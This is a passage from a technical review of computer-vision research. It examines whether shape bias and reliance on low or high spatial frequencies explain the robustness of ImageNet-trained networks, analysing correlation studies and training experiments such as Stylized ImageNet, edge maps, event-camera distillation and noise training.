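| 5 | 0.78 | 7.92 | 56.1 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 |

Accuracy on concepts and under adversarial attack rises until low-frequency reliance reaches about 0.75, then falls. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that some low-frequency reliance helps on these tests but too much hurts. For ordinary photographs and corruptions, they report that accuracy falls steadily as this reliance increases, although in this series accuracy on ImageNet-C hardly changes up to a budget of 0.25.

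It may be wrong to say that a network relies "too much" on low frequencies, because the score is the ratio of accuracy on low-pass images to ordinary accuracy, and it can rise even as accuracy on those images falls. Multiplying the score by ordinary accuracy gives the average accuracy on low-pass images, which is about 47% at a budget of 0, 53% at 0.25 and 44% at 5. So at large budgets, a rising score does not mean that the network uses coarse information better.

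Models with almost the same low-frequency reliance can differ widely in robustness. DeepAugment scores 0.77 and the adversarially trained model with a budget of 5 scores 0.78, but they classify 54.4% and 30.7% of ImageNet-C correctly. Much of this gap reflects ordinary accuracy, which is 76.7% for DeepAugment and 56.1% for the other model. Dividing accuracy on ImageNet-C by ordinary accuracy, as the score does for filtered images, allows for this difference. DeepAugment keeps 71% of its accuracy, the adversarially trained model 55%, and the baseline, with a low-frequency reliance of only 0.63, 54%. Both training methods therefore raised low-frequency reliance by about the same amount, but only DeepAugment made the network more robust to corruption.

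### High-frequency reliance

The hypothesis predicts that models that can classify by fine detail alone will generalise worse. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite for every test group except adversarial attacks, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.79 across all 48 models. The 0.79 correlation, with robustness, is the strongest between any of their six measures and any test group when all 48 models are included.

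It is based on a very small range of high-frequency reliance scores, from 0 to 0.13, and 42 of the 48 models score 0.02 or less. The following table shows the supplement's figures, averaged across models with similar scores.

| High-frequency reliance | Models | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | PGD attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 13 | 68.9 | 37.8 | 58.0 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
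| 0.02 | 7 | 79.4 | 51.0 | 32.2 |
| 0.03 to 0.13 | 6 | 74.2 | 52.3 | 26.9 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-C rises by 13 points between scores of 0.00 and 0.02, then barely changes. Gavrikov and Keuper saw the same pattern in their scatterplots, where accuracy climbs steeply as models start to classify some high-pass images and then levels off or falls. They call the correlation slightly deceptive for this reason.

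The rows also contain different kinds of models. All 13 in the first row are adversarially trained, and six of the seven in the third use modern training recipes. The steep part of the curve may therefore show only that adversarial training lowers in-distribution accuracy and that modern recipes raise it. Within the adversarially trained group, the correlation of 0.81 between the score and in-distribution accuracy depends mainly on score differences of less than 0.005. Both the score and accuracy fall as the attack budget grows.

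NoisyMix and PRIME, two augmentation methods, allow a cleaner comparison. Their ordinary accuracies are almost equal (77.1% and 76.9%), but their high-frequency reliance is 0.01 and 0.13, a difference that covers nearly the full range. PRIME is only one point better on ImageNet-C, while NoisyMix is better by 3.6 points on ImageNet-R and by 20 points under attack. A high score is not sufficient for robustness either. The model trained only on Stylized ImageNet scores 0.04, higher than most, but is slightly less accurate on ImageNet-C than the baseline. Its score is also odd, because texture that indicates the class typically lies at high frequencies, and its training images had no such texture.

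Even PRIME, the model that relies most on high frequencies, recognises few images from this band. Gavrikov and Keuper put its average accuracy on them at 9%, and its score of 0.13 and ordinary accuracy imply about 10%. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore claim only that it seems reasonable for a model to draw some of its evidence from high frequencies.

"High" is also relative here, because the two mildest high-pass filters leave the whole human channel in the image. A model could score well on those images by using frequencies that people use too.

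Gavrikov and Keuper offer two explanations for the positive correlation. The first is that fine detail contains real information about the object, which gives models that can use it more evidence. In support, they argue that the correlation appears on many semantically different datasets, which are unlikely to all contain the same shortcuts. The second is that the gains come from quirks of the datasets, such as frequency patterns that happen to accompany a class, without any improvement in the network's representation. They worry about this second possibility because the high-pass images contain almost nothing that seems to identify the object, yet a few heavily augmented models classify a fair number of them correctly.

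The first argument is weaker than it looks, because at least half of the tests reuse or imitate the validation photographs, and a shortcut in ImageNet could easily help on all of them. Renditions and sketches are a better test, since Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) report in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that frequency shortcuts help on shifted images that keep their texture and hurt on renditions. Among the 33 models without adversarial training, high-frequency reliance correlates with accuracy on both ImageNet-R (0.57) and ImageNet-Sketch (0.67). This favours the first reading but doesn't settle the matter, because all six models with scores above 0.02 were trained on heavily altered images. That training may have both prepared them for renditions and taught them to use faint detail, without one causing the other.

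### The critical band

For the critical band, the poster gives these correlations:

| Test group | Bandwidth: all 48 | AT | Others | Peak noise sensitivity: all 48 | AT | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.57 | 0.30 | 0.81 | n.s. |
| Robustness | −0.76 | −0.62 | −0.54 | n.s. | 0.81 | n.s. |
| Concepts | −0.31 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | −0.38 |
| Adversarial | 0.49 | 0.65 | n.s. | −0.43 | n.s. | −0.39 |

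Models with narrower, more human-like bands are more accurate on ordinary and corrupted photographs, as the hypothesis predicts, but less accurate under attack. The third property, centre frequency, has no significant correlation with accuracy on any test group, either across all models or within the two subsets.

The paper's text describes the bandwidth results differently from its table of measurements. Gavrikov and Keuper write that adversarially trained models accumulate at the lowest bandwidths, and that it remains to be discovered whether any other ResNet-50 has a narrow band. In the table, however, ten of the 15 adversarially trained models have bands wider than seven octaves, no other model exceeds 6.35, and the narrowest band, 3.71 octaves, belongs to the model trained with the A1H recipe. They also describe the correlation between bandwidth and adversarial robustness as negative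 and the one with concepts as positive, but the poster lists them as 0.49 and −0.31. The text's statements would all be right if they referred to how narrow the band is instead of how wide. The table, scatterplots and poster are consistent with one another, so they are more reliable than the text.

The correlation comes largely from differences between groups of models. Adversarially trained models have wide bands and mediocre accuracy on corrupted images, while the ten training recipes have narrow bands, from 3.71 to 4.67 octaves, and high accuracy. Among the 23 models in neither group, bandwidth has a correlation of −0.04 with accuracy on ImageNet-C and 0.24 with accuracy on the validation set. The latter is not significant and has the wrong sign. Among the ten recipes, the correlation with ImageNet-C accuracy is about −0.1. Outside adversarial training, bandwidth therefore separates the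 recipes from the other models but barely predicts accuracy within either group.

The contrastive model DINO and AugMix illustrate this. Their fitted bands are identical, with a bandwidth of 4.74 octaves, a centre at 38.85 cycles per image and a peak sensitivity of 1.00. Yet DINO classifies 39.6% of ImageNet-C correctly and AugMix 50.8%, an 11-point gap that their two-point difference in ordinary accuracy cannot account for. Eleven more models share the same fit, partly because the test is coarse, and the accuracies of all 13 range from 37.8 to 55.3% on ImageNet-C and from 13.3 to 50.7% under attack. DINO and AugMix do differ in low-frequency reliance, at 0.44 and 0.74 respectively.

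Subramanian and colleagues proposed that narrowing a network's band to the human width might make it more robust. For corruptions, the overall correlation of −0.76 seems to support this, but it has the weaknesses just described. The correlation also depends on the revised version of the test. When Gavrikov and Keuper scored their models on the original 16 classes, bandwidth did not correlate with accuracy across all models, with or without normalisation.

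The proposal holds up less well for adversarial attacks. As in the earlier study, the more robust adversarially trained networks have wider bands. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite trend among ordinary networks, but it does not reappear in the 33 models here. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They trained networks to favour the human channel, which made the networks less robust to attack.

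Peak noise sensitivity is even less informative, because 34 of the 48 models have a value of exactly 1.00. At that value, even the weakest noise in the test halves accuracy at the curve's peak, so weaker noise might have separated these models. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the measure cannot capture trends in a comparison like theirs. Six of the 14 lower values belong to models trained with large attack budgets, which also have low ordinary accuracy. This explains the correlation of 0.81 within that group.

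### How the biases relate to one another

Researchers often treat shape bias and a preference for low frequencies as two descriptions of the same property. Texture is mostly fine, local detail, so a network that ignores high frequencies should have to classify by shape. Gavrikov and Keuper report a correlation of 0.66 between the two scores across the 48 models.

The correlation is nearly perfect (0.99) among the adversarially trained models, where both scores rise with the attack budget. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) examined the rise in shape bias in several architectures, including transformers, and also looked to frequency to explain it. If attacks mainly alter high frequencies, training against them teaches the network to rely less on that band, which contains much of the texture.

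Among the other 33 models, the correlation is only about 0.39. The model trained only on Stylized ImageNet has the highest shape bias of all (0.81), but it relies less on low frequencies (0.56) than the baseline (0.63), which has a shape bias of 0.21. Three contrastive models trained with MoCo also combine above-average shape bias (0.30 to 0.33) with low scores on low-pass images (0.55 to 0.56).

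These exceptions make sense because neither shape nor texture is confined to one frequency range. A sharp outline contains high frequencies as well as low ones, which is why blurring softens it, and broad stripes or folds of skin are low-frequency textures. In the supplement, training on Stylized ImageNet reduced accuracy on the lowest frequencies but raised it considerably in the middle of the range. That network may well recognise shapes by their contours, which a strong low-pass filter destroys.

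Two experiments go beyond correlation. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), blurring the input to a standard ResNet-101 raised its shape bias to 0.8 without retraining. Shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the blur. Removing high frequencies is therefore enough to make a network classify cue-conflict images by shape. But blurring did not help the network generalise, since a slightly weaker blur reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 6 percentage points.

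The other experiment adds noise to the training images. Diffusion models learn to generate pictures by removing noise from them, and some have a human-level shape bias when used as classifiers. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested whether the noise is responsible, and found that training a network on noisy images shifted it towards low frequencies and raised its shape bias. One of the 48 models is a ResNet-50 trained in this way. Its low-frequency reliance is 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the baseline, and its shape bias is 0.51, compared with 0.21. It scores 3.3 points higher than the baseline on ImageNet-C but 8.9 points lower on ordinary photographs.

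Across these 48 models, those with more shape bias tend to have wider critical bands (correlation 0.62), so they are more human-like on one measure and less so on the other. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite relation in their 76 networks, where more shape bias went with narrower bands. More low-frequency reliance also goes with wider bands here (0.59). The strongest correlation between any two measures is −0.79, between bandwidth and high-frequency reliance, so the models with the most human-like bands tend to be those that can use the fine detail people miss. Adversarial training contributes heavily to all three correlations, because it raises shape bias and low-frequency reliance, removes high-frequency reliance and widens the band.

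A comparison at similar ordinary accuracy removes some of these group differences. Shape bias predicted robustness well among the 14 models without adversarial training whose validation accuracy lies between 75 and 78%. The same calculation for the other measures, from the rounded figures in the supplement, gives these correlations:

| Test | Shape bias | Low-frequency reliance | High-frequency reliance | Bandwidth |
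|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

None of the correlations with bandwidth is significant, while all those with the other three measures are. These results are as exploratory as the earlier ones for shape bias, but this contrast is large.

Low-frequency reliance predicts robustness as well as shape bias does. The two have a correlation of 0.95 in these 14 models, so no statistical adjustment could reliably separate their effects in so small a sample. Low- and high-frequency reliance both correlate positively with robustness, which also suggests that the more robust models are better at recognising objects when part of the spectrum is missing, whichever part it is.

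## Experiments that train models to rely on shape

To test whether shape bias causes robustness, several groups have trained networks in ways that increase their shape bias, then checked whether the networks handle distribution shift better. This training also changes other things, so most of the disagreement is about what produced the gains.

### Training on Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks rely on texture because texture is enough for the task, so they built Stylized ImageNet, in which it is useless. They repainted each photograph once, drawing the styles from a collection of 79,434 paintings. The method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), works on the responses of a trained network's filters. It rescales and shifts each filter's responses to the photograph until their mean and spread match its responses to the painting. If x is a filter's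 response at one position in the photograph, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses over all positions, and μ_p and σ_p are the same quantities for the painting, the new response is

x′ = σ_p (x − μ)/σ + μ_p.

A second network turns the new responses back into a picture. Strong and weak responses stay in the same positions, so the picture keeps the layout of the object but takes its colours and brushwork from the painting.

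Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, to check that local texture no longer revealed the class. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Trained and tested on photographs (%) | Trained and tested on stylised pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
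| ResNet-50 | no set limit | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A network that sees only patches 9 pixels wide reaches 70% accuracy on photographs but only 10% on stylised pictures, so a network has to combine information across the image to classify stylised pictures well. Features learned from stylised pictures also transfer better to photographs than the reverse. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures reaches 82.6% on photographs, whereas one trained on photographs reaches 16.4% on stylised pictures.

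Training on the stylised pictures alone raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81. *The Shape of Events* objects that this kind of training prepares a network for the cue-conflict test, because style transfer produced both the training and the test images. Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used a different algorithm for each set. The objection is still partly valid, since both algorithms give photographs a texture from another image. However, the network trained on stylised pictures also gave more shape answers than the ordinary one on conflict images made without style transfer, by cutting textures to an outline.

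Geirhos and colleagues distorted photographs with two kinds of noise, reduced contrast, high-pass and low-pass filters, and a set of local warps called eidolons. The stylised network was more accurate than the ordinary one under almost all of these distortions and often matched people, although its training included none of them. Earlier experiments, by contrast, had found that training on one distortion generally gave no protection against others. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that noise, rain and snow easily disrupt local texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. They suggest that people are robust for the same reason.

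Low-pass filtering was the exception. It hurt the stylised network more than the ordinary one, perhaps partly because paintings contain a lot of fine detail.

This is the best single experiment in favour of the hypothesis because it used one architecture, changed the bias by a very large amount, and improved performance on distortions absent from training. Its weakness appears in the other versions of the training.

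### Stylised pictures alone or mixed with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures and photographs together, then fine-tuned a copy on photographs. The table compares the versions. The detection column gives mean average precision, where higher is better, on Pascal VOC 2007, a test in which a system draws boxes around objects. The ImageNet-C column gives error relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

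| Training | ImageNet, top-1 (%) | Detection | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised pictures, whose shape bias is 0.81, gained nothing in detection or on ImageNet-C overall. Its ImageNet-C average combines large gains on some corruptions with large losses on others. Its error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise and from 71.4 to 63.6 for reduced contrast, but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 76.8 to 89.3 for JPEG compression.

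The stylised network is more robust than the baseline relative to its poor ordinary accuracy. Based on the accuracies that Gavrikov and Keuper measured for the same training, it keeps about 66% of its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C, while the baseline keeps 54%. However, the baseline still classifies slightly more of the corrupted photographs correctly.

Mixing in photographs gave the largest gain on ImageNet-C, with lower error on all 15 corruptions except zoom blur and brightness. Fine-tuning on photographs then restored ordinary accuracy and improved detection, but lost 4.5 of the 7.4 points gained on ImageNet-C.

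The paper gives no shape bias for the two mixed versions. In *The Shape of Events*, a ResNet-34 trained on both photographs and stylised pictures had a shape bias of 0.43, about halfway between the usual values for training on either alone. Fine-tuning on photographs probably lowers shape bias further, because texture is informative again. If so, neither robustness nor detection improves steadily with shape bias. The most shape-biased version is the least robust of the three to corruption, and the version best at detection may have the least shape bias.

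The amount of training also differed. All three versions started from a network already trained on ImageNet. One then received 60 passes through the stylised pictures, and the mixed version received 45 passes through a set twice as large. The last version received 60 more passes through the photographs. The baseline had no extra training, so longer training may account for some of the improvement, especially the gain of 0.6 points in ordinary accuracy. A baseline with the same number of extra passes through photographs would have shown whether it did.

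### Edges instead of paintings

Repainting both removes informative texture and adds thousands of new styles. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects by replacing the stylised pictures with edge maps, black-and-white pictures that show only the contours a trained edge detector finds. Edge maps preserve shape and remove texture without adding new styles. If shape bias produces robustness, training on edge maps should improve robustness at least as much as training on stylised pictures.

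They compared several kinds of training image, each of which combines the ingredients of Stylized ImageNet differently.

| Training images | Source of style | Keeps the photograph's own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | none added | yes |
| Edge maps | none added | no |
| Stylised photographs | paintings | yes |
| Stylised photographs, second version | other ImageNet photographs | yes |
| Stylised edge maps | paintings | no |
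| Stylised edge maps, second version | other ImageNet photographs | no |
| Blend of stylised edge map and photograph | paintings | yes |

The blend averages the two pictures pixel by pixel, with equal weight.

The experiments used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Most networks trained for 75 passes on one of the altered sets, then for another 75 on that set plus the photographs. The baseline trained for 100 passes on the photographs only.

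Mummadi and colleagues added style randomisation because a network can pick up texture again as soon as it is given photographs. The method uses the AdaIN equation but replaces the painting's mean and standard deviation with random numbers, between −1 and 1 for the mean and between 0.1 and 1 for the standard deviation. This happens inside the network during training, before each of its four stages, so that the statistics that carry style become unreliable.

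They measured reliance on shape by counting shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images and by testing accuracy on photographs cut into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled. Shuffling destroys the overall shape but preserves the texture within each piece. All the networks had classified these photographs correctly before the shuffling, so low accuracy indicates that a network needs the overall shape.

| Training | Shape answers (of 400) | Accuracy on shuffled photographs (%) |
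|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 63 | 67.2 |
| Photographs, style randomisation | 86 | 42.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 144 | 38.5 |
| Stylised photographs, style randomisation | 156 | 35.0 |
| Edge maps | 155 | 34.1 |
| Edge maps, style randomisation | 193 | 28.4 |

By both measures, networks trained on edge maps relied on shape at least as much as those trained on stylised photographs. Their lead of 155 shape answers to 144 on one measure is small enough to be chance, but 193 to 156 on the other is harder to dismiss. Both kinds of training gave the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. But only training on stylised photographs considerably improved robustness to corruption, while training on edge maps raised shape bias without consistently improving robustness.

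Results from the other training sets also suggest that shape bias does not cause robustness. Shape bias was highest after training on stylised edge maps, which contain no texture from the photograph. Training on blends of those edge maps and the photographs gave the highest robustness but much lower shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from training on many styles in pictures that still resemble photographs, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

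A further experiment suggests that style variation might work without teaching a network new shape features. Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each filter's responses. Doing this on stylised images was enough to raise shape bias considerably, and doing it on corrupted images did the same for robustness. The network must already have contained features that respond to shape and features that survive corruption, but it gave them little weight.

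The unequal length of training does not undermine the main comparison, because the edge and stylised networks followed the same schedule. The small scale is a bigger concern, because coarse shape may be enough to identify objects among 20 classes but not among 1,000, and a ResNet-18 may divide its capacity between cues differently from a larger network. Edge maps also differ from stylised pictures in more than style, since they have no colour or shading and their thin lines look less like anything in a photograph.

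### What the edge-map result refutes

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* cites this experiment as a counterexample to a causal link between shape bias and robustness to corruption. The experiment does refute the claim that raising shape bias is enough to improve robustness, because the edge networks were not consistently more robust.

Shape bias could still be useful even if training that raises it does not improve accuracy. For example, training on edge maps might raise shape bias by 0.2, and each extra 0.1 might add one point of accuracy on corrupted photographs, for a gain of two points. The same training might also make the network depend on thin contours, which blur wipes out, and this might lower accuracy by two points, leaving no overall change. To rule this out, an experiment would have to raise shape bias without any such side effect, and no method exists for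 doing so.

Models trained on the blended images were the most robust but had a much lower shape bias, so any effect of shape bias in these experiments mattered less than varied styles and realistic texture. Shape bias is therefore a poor target when choosing a training method, even if it has a small effect of its own.

### Methods that target the bias, over repeated runs

Many later methods try to reduce texture bias without giving up ordinary accuracy. Shape-texture debiased training is one of them. It creates conflict images during training, with the shape of one ImageNet picture and the texture of another, and teaches the network both classes at once. If y_s is the shape class, y_t the texture class and γ a number between 0 and 1, the target is

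y = γ y_s + (1 − γ) y_t.

With γ = 0.8, for example, the network should give 80% of its probability to the shape class and 20% to the texture class. The network is meant to use both cues, so a shape bias of 1 would count as a failure.

Other methods work inside the network. InfoDrop switches off responses to repetitive patches more often than responses to edges and corners. SagNet mixes the style statistics of different images and trains the network to discard style information. Permuted AdaIN (pAdaIN) also exchanges style statistics but has a simpler training objective than SagNet.

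Two runs of the same method can differ, so a single run of each is a poor basis for comparison. The testbed mentioned earlier therefore includes several ResNet-50s trained with each method. The table averages the published results over ten runs per method, or nine for DeepAugment. A higher cue-conflict score means more shape answers, but the score is not the shape bias ratio.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Cue conflict | ImageNet-R (%) | Edge drawings (%) |
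|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 55.3 | 54.2 | 25.0 | 59.5 |
| Debiased training | 74.0 | 29.1 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| DeepAugment | 72.8 | 30.1 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| InfoDrop | 72.9 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 19.0 |
| SagNet | 73.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 27.1 |
| pAdaIN | 73.0 | 21.3 | 21.5 | 20.9 |

The three methods that work inside the network barely changed the cue-conflict score, and two of them lowered it. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, none did clearly better than ordinary training. InfoDrop scored 0.2 points higher, but the difference is not significant in a t-test on the ten runs.

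Scores on edge drawings varied so much between runs that a single run could mislead. Models scored between 17.9% and 28.9% with ordinary training, and between 13.1% and 23.8% with InfoDrop. Comparing the best InfoDrop run with the worst ordinary one would show a gain of about six points, although InfoDrop is almost four points worse on average. However, all the methods used a common training schedule by default, and some might do better with settings chosen for them.

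Debiased training is more successful. It raised the cue-conflict score by about 7 points and accuracy on ImageNet-R by almost 5, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. These gains are far larger than the variation between runs. But DeepAugment, which distorts photographs without setting shape against texture, produced nearly the same scores on both tests. Debiased training also exposes a network to many new textures and to mixed labels, either of which might help by itself. Its gains are therefore compatible with Mummadi and colleagues' explanation.

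The change in bias again predicted the size of the benefit poorly. Training on Stylized ImageNet raised the cue-conflict score by 32 points, more than four times as much as debiased training did, but gained only half as much on ImageNet-R. SagNet recognised more sketches than a model with ordinary training (60.4% against 56.3%), although its cue-conflict score was lower.

### Learning from an event camera

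An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so its output consists mostly of contours. *The Shape of Events*, published in September 2026, uses such recordings to teach an ordinary network about shape. The recordings came from an existing dataset, made by showing ImageNet photographs on a monitor and filming them with an event camera.

The method is knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the class probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher saw the event recording of a picture, while the student, a ResNet-34, saw the photograph. The student minimised

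L = (1 − α) L_label + α T² L_teacher,

where L_label measures its error against the correct class and L_teacher the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. The temperature T, set to 3, makes both sets of probabilities less extreme, so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible. One student had α = 0.2, and another had α = 1 and learned only from the teacher.

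The next table compares these students with other ResNet-34 networks from the same experiments. The fifth column is accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch divided by ordinary accuracy, and the last is accuracy on the photographs with noise in the highest frequency band.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | Sketches ÷ ImageNet | High-frequency noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.21 | 73.9 | 23.7 | 0.32 | 44.3 |
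| Photographs with added noise | 0.26 | 74.4 | 25.4 | 0.34 | 58.2 |
| Edge-map teacher, α = 0.2 | 0.27 | 71.2 | 27.9 | 0.39 | 35.6 |
| Event teacher, α = 0.2 | 0.38 | 69.7 | 28.1 | 0.40 | 57.5 |
| Photographs and Stylized ImageNet | 0.43 | 72.2 | 30.8 | 0.43 | 61.8 |
| Event teacher, α = 1 | 0.49 | 53.5 | 24.5 | 0.46 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training | 0.57 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 0.32 | 64.5 |

The results on sketches support the hypothesis unusually well. Apart from adversarial training, every increase in shape bias in the table goes with a larger share of accuracy kept. Adding three control networks gives a Spearman correlation of 0.97 across nine networks, calculated from the published figures. Some of this trend arises because the share is relative to ordinary accuracy, which is lower for several of the shape-biased networks, but the trend holds without the student that has the lowest ordinary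 accuracy.

The adversarially trained network is an exception to this pattern. It had the highest shape bias but recognised fewer sketches than the baseline. It also did worse than the baseline on black-and-white versions of photographs and on edge drawings, and no better on silhouettes. Its shape answers on cue-conflict images evidently do not reflect an ability to recognise objects by shape alone.

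The training images may explain the difference. Event recordings, edge maps and stylised images all show objects without their usual texture, as sketches do, whereas adversarial training uses slightly altered photographs. If models improve on sketches because their training images resemble sketches, training on the first three kinds of image would raise both shape bias and sketch accuracy without one causing the other.

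Results on corrupted images were mixed, as in the experiments with edge maps. *The Shape of Events* reports that the event-trained students did better than the baseline under JPEG compression and fog. They had little advantage under blur and sometimes did worse. Under pixelation, reduced contrast and elastic distortion, they did better only when the corruption was mild. Under the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, they did about as well as the baseline or worse.

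This last result seems to conflict with their resistance to high-frequency noise. The proposed explanation is that ordinary camera-like noise covers all frequencies, including the low and middle bands that contain most of the information about edges. Training on contours makes a network less dependent on fine texture but more dependent on those bands, and so more vulnerable to noise in them. A side effect like this could cancel a benefit of shape bias in the experiment by Mummadi and colleagues.

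Distillation itself does not explain the higher shape bias. A student that learned from a ResNet-34 trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.21, the same as the baseline. Several other differences remain:

- The event teacher was right only 48% of the time on its own recordings, so its probabilities were probably less certain than those of a teacher trained on photographs. The paper argues that uncertainty alone would not favour shape, but it does not test a photograph-trained teacher of equal accuracy.
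- While learning from the teacher, the student saw the centre of each photograph without distortions. While learning from labels, it saw random crops as small as 8% of the image. A small crop often cuts off most of an object's outline, so the student with α = 1, which saw no random crops, may have had another reason to use shape.
- Every network used the same random seed, so the figures contain no estimate of how much a second run would differ.

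With a stronger training recipe with 300 passes through the data, the event-trained student's advantage on sketches shrank from 4.4 to 2.0 points, and its ordinary accuracy was about 5 points lower than the baseline's. Under a standard single-step adversarial attack, the student now scored 28.7%, below the baseline's 34.7%. With ResNet-50, the architecture in most of the earlier comparisons, event training lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 11 points.

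### A prediction about surviving edges

If shape bias helps a network generalise, shape-biased networks should do better than others on pictures that have lost their texture but kept some of their edges. Borji (July 2026) tested this prediction in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* by comparing architectures, without training any network to rely on shape.

Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, Borji's makes a large change that leaves the model's answer correct, although people can no longer recognise the picture. For a picture x with class y, it searches for an x′ with

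‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y,

where the left-hand side of the inequality is the overall size of the change and ε its minimum. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. At ε = 5, a standard measure found no similarity left between the textures of the original and altered pictures, while their edge maps still overlapped moderately, with a score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

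Borji used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, to make such pictures and tested how well other networks could classify them. A vision transformer did worse than the second convolutional network, although transformers usually have more shape bias and so should have made better use of the surviving edges. At every ε from 2.5 upwards, the transformer's accuracy, as a fraction of its accuracy on the unaltered pictures, was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the convolutional network's. Borji concludes that texture bias does not explain the gap between people and models on these pictures.

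The test is weak evidence about shape bias. Borji took the transformer's shape bias from earlier work on other models and did not measure it. The transformer was also small, trained from scratch and less accurate than either convolutional network. It scored 83.2% on ordinary pictures, while the convolutional networks scored 93.5% and 90.2%. Dividing by accuracy on ordinary pictures corrects for only part of that difference.

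The attack also seems to give convolutional networks an advantage. VGG-11 correctly classified 93% of the unaltered pictures and 96.5% of those altered for ResNet-18 at ε = 2.5, so the alteration must have added evidence for the correct class that a second convolutional network could use. A transformer processes images differently and may have been unable to use this evidence, whatever its shape bias.

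The remaining edges also probably contained too little information for any observer to classify the pictures. The accuracy of a classifier trained on edge maps fell from 60% on unaltered pictures to 19% at ε = 5 and to chance at ε = 16. In a pilot study with five people, who presumably had a strong shape bias, accuracy was 63% at ε = 5 and 8% at ε = 16. A fairer test would compare two networks with the same architecture but different measured shape bias, using pictures that people can still recognise from the remaining edges.

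## Experiments that change which frequencies a model uses

Spatial frequency is easier to control than shape, because a filter can remove a chosen range of frequencies from an image, but none can remove texture alone. Researchers have therefore used noise, filters and scrambling to change which frequencies a network relies on, then measured whether it generalises better.

### Noise training and the trade-off with fog

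Two common ways of making networks robust are to add random noise to the training images and to train on adversarial examples. Both help against noise and many kinds of blur, but make networks worse at recognising objects in fog or at low contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues investigated why in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

Their explanation depends on which frequencies each corruption changes. If X is a photograph and C(X) is its corrupted version, the difference C(X) − X is an image with its own frequency spectrum. For fog and reduced contrast, most of the difference lies at low frequencies. For many kinds of blur, a larger share lies at high frequencies, because blur removes fine detail. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs contain so little energy at high frequencies that the noise overwhelms the signal there first.

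Yin and colleagues summarise each corruption by its share of high-frequency energy,

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where H is a high-pass filter. They compared this share with the change in accuracy that each training method produced on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. Noise training and adversarial training helped most on corruptions with a large share and did harm on those with a small one.

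Yin and colleagues repeated most of the comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-50. They trained one network on images with added noise of varying strength. Two others had a fixed filter applied to their input images during both training and testing. The low-pass filter kept only patterns of up to 22 cycles per image along each axis. The high-pass filter, as the paper defines it, removed only the average brightness and patterns that vary in a single direction, such as purely vertical stripes. The last network was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen for accuracy on ordinary photographs. They left out its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes similar ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities for each corruption.

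| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 58.8 |

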